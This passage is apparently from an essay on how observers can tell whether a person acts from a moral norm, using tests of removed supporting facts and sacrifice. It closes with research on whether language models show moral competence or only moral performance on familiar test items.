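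**The supporting fact is removed.** This is the moral version of spoiling the rat's pellets, and cultivated meat and the leftover beef at the wedding are both examples. If someone who gave up meat to spare animals eats the beef, the harm to animals probably made a difference to her, though she may have missed beef for years and welcomed an excuse. If she refuses, she may have any of the reasons people have for refusing cultivated meat, or she may value the habit as Owens describes.

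An observer can get better evidence by seeing how a person responds when the facts change in a way she won't like. Suppose a vegetarian who loves cheese learns that dairy farms kill many male calves soon after birth. If she avoids meat because farms kill animals, she now has a reason to reconsider eating cheese. If she gives it up, her own tastes can't explain the change. If she doesn't, she may be weak-willed or may think that her one purchase makes no difference, and the observer would have to ask her which.

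**Following the norm requires a sacrifice.** Kant's shopkeeper is honest while honesty is profitable, so we learn more by seeing whether he stays honest when it loses him money. The sacrifice has to matter to the person making it. Carol gives up nothing when she refuses a steak, so her perfect record is weaker evidence than a single refusal by someone who longs for one. That longing doesn't count against the person who refuses. Owens points out that a truthful woman may regret losing a promotion over her refusal to flatter her boss, as long as she never seriously considers lying to get it.

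When a person sacrifices a lot to follow a norm, we learn that something matters to her, but not what. Gandhi went hungry because of his promise to his mother, and other people might go hungry out of pride, fear of hell or stubbornness. There is also no obvious point at which giving in shows the norm was never hers. A vegetarian who eats meat when she would otherwise starve may have valued animals all along.

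These tests measure what a person would do in a range of situations, while moral worth is credit for what she actually did. Markovits gives the example of a man who loves his dog fanatically. He risks his life to save strangers, but he would have left them if his dog had needed rescuing at the same time. Markovits thinks he still deserves full credit for saving them. If she is right, a woman who refuses meat today out of concern for animals deserves credit for that refusal, even if she would give in after a week of hunger or when faced with an unfamiliar menu. The tests can help us guess her motive today and judge how far to rely on her tomorrow, but she needn't pass all of them to have acted well.

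### Language models

Researchers ask a similar question about language models. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance, giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, basing those answers on morally relevant considerations. According to UAB Reporter (2026), they argued that existing tests can't establish competence, partly because the standard questions and answers already appear in the models' training data.

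One recommended test uses unfamiliar cases in which some details matter and others don't. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Removing a familiar cue can also be revealing, since some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

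*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people who were not experts in ethics. The models generally did better on standard stories. On new stories that mixed morally important details with irrelevant ones, several models were significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that high scores on familiar stories can be misleading. It would be harder to test whether a model still gives the right answer when it stands to lose something, because it isn't clear what, if anything, a model loses by doing so.
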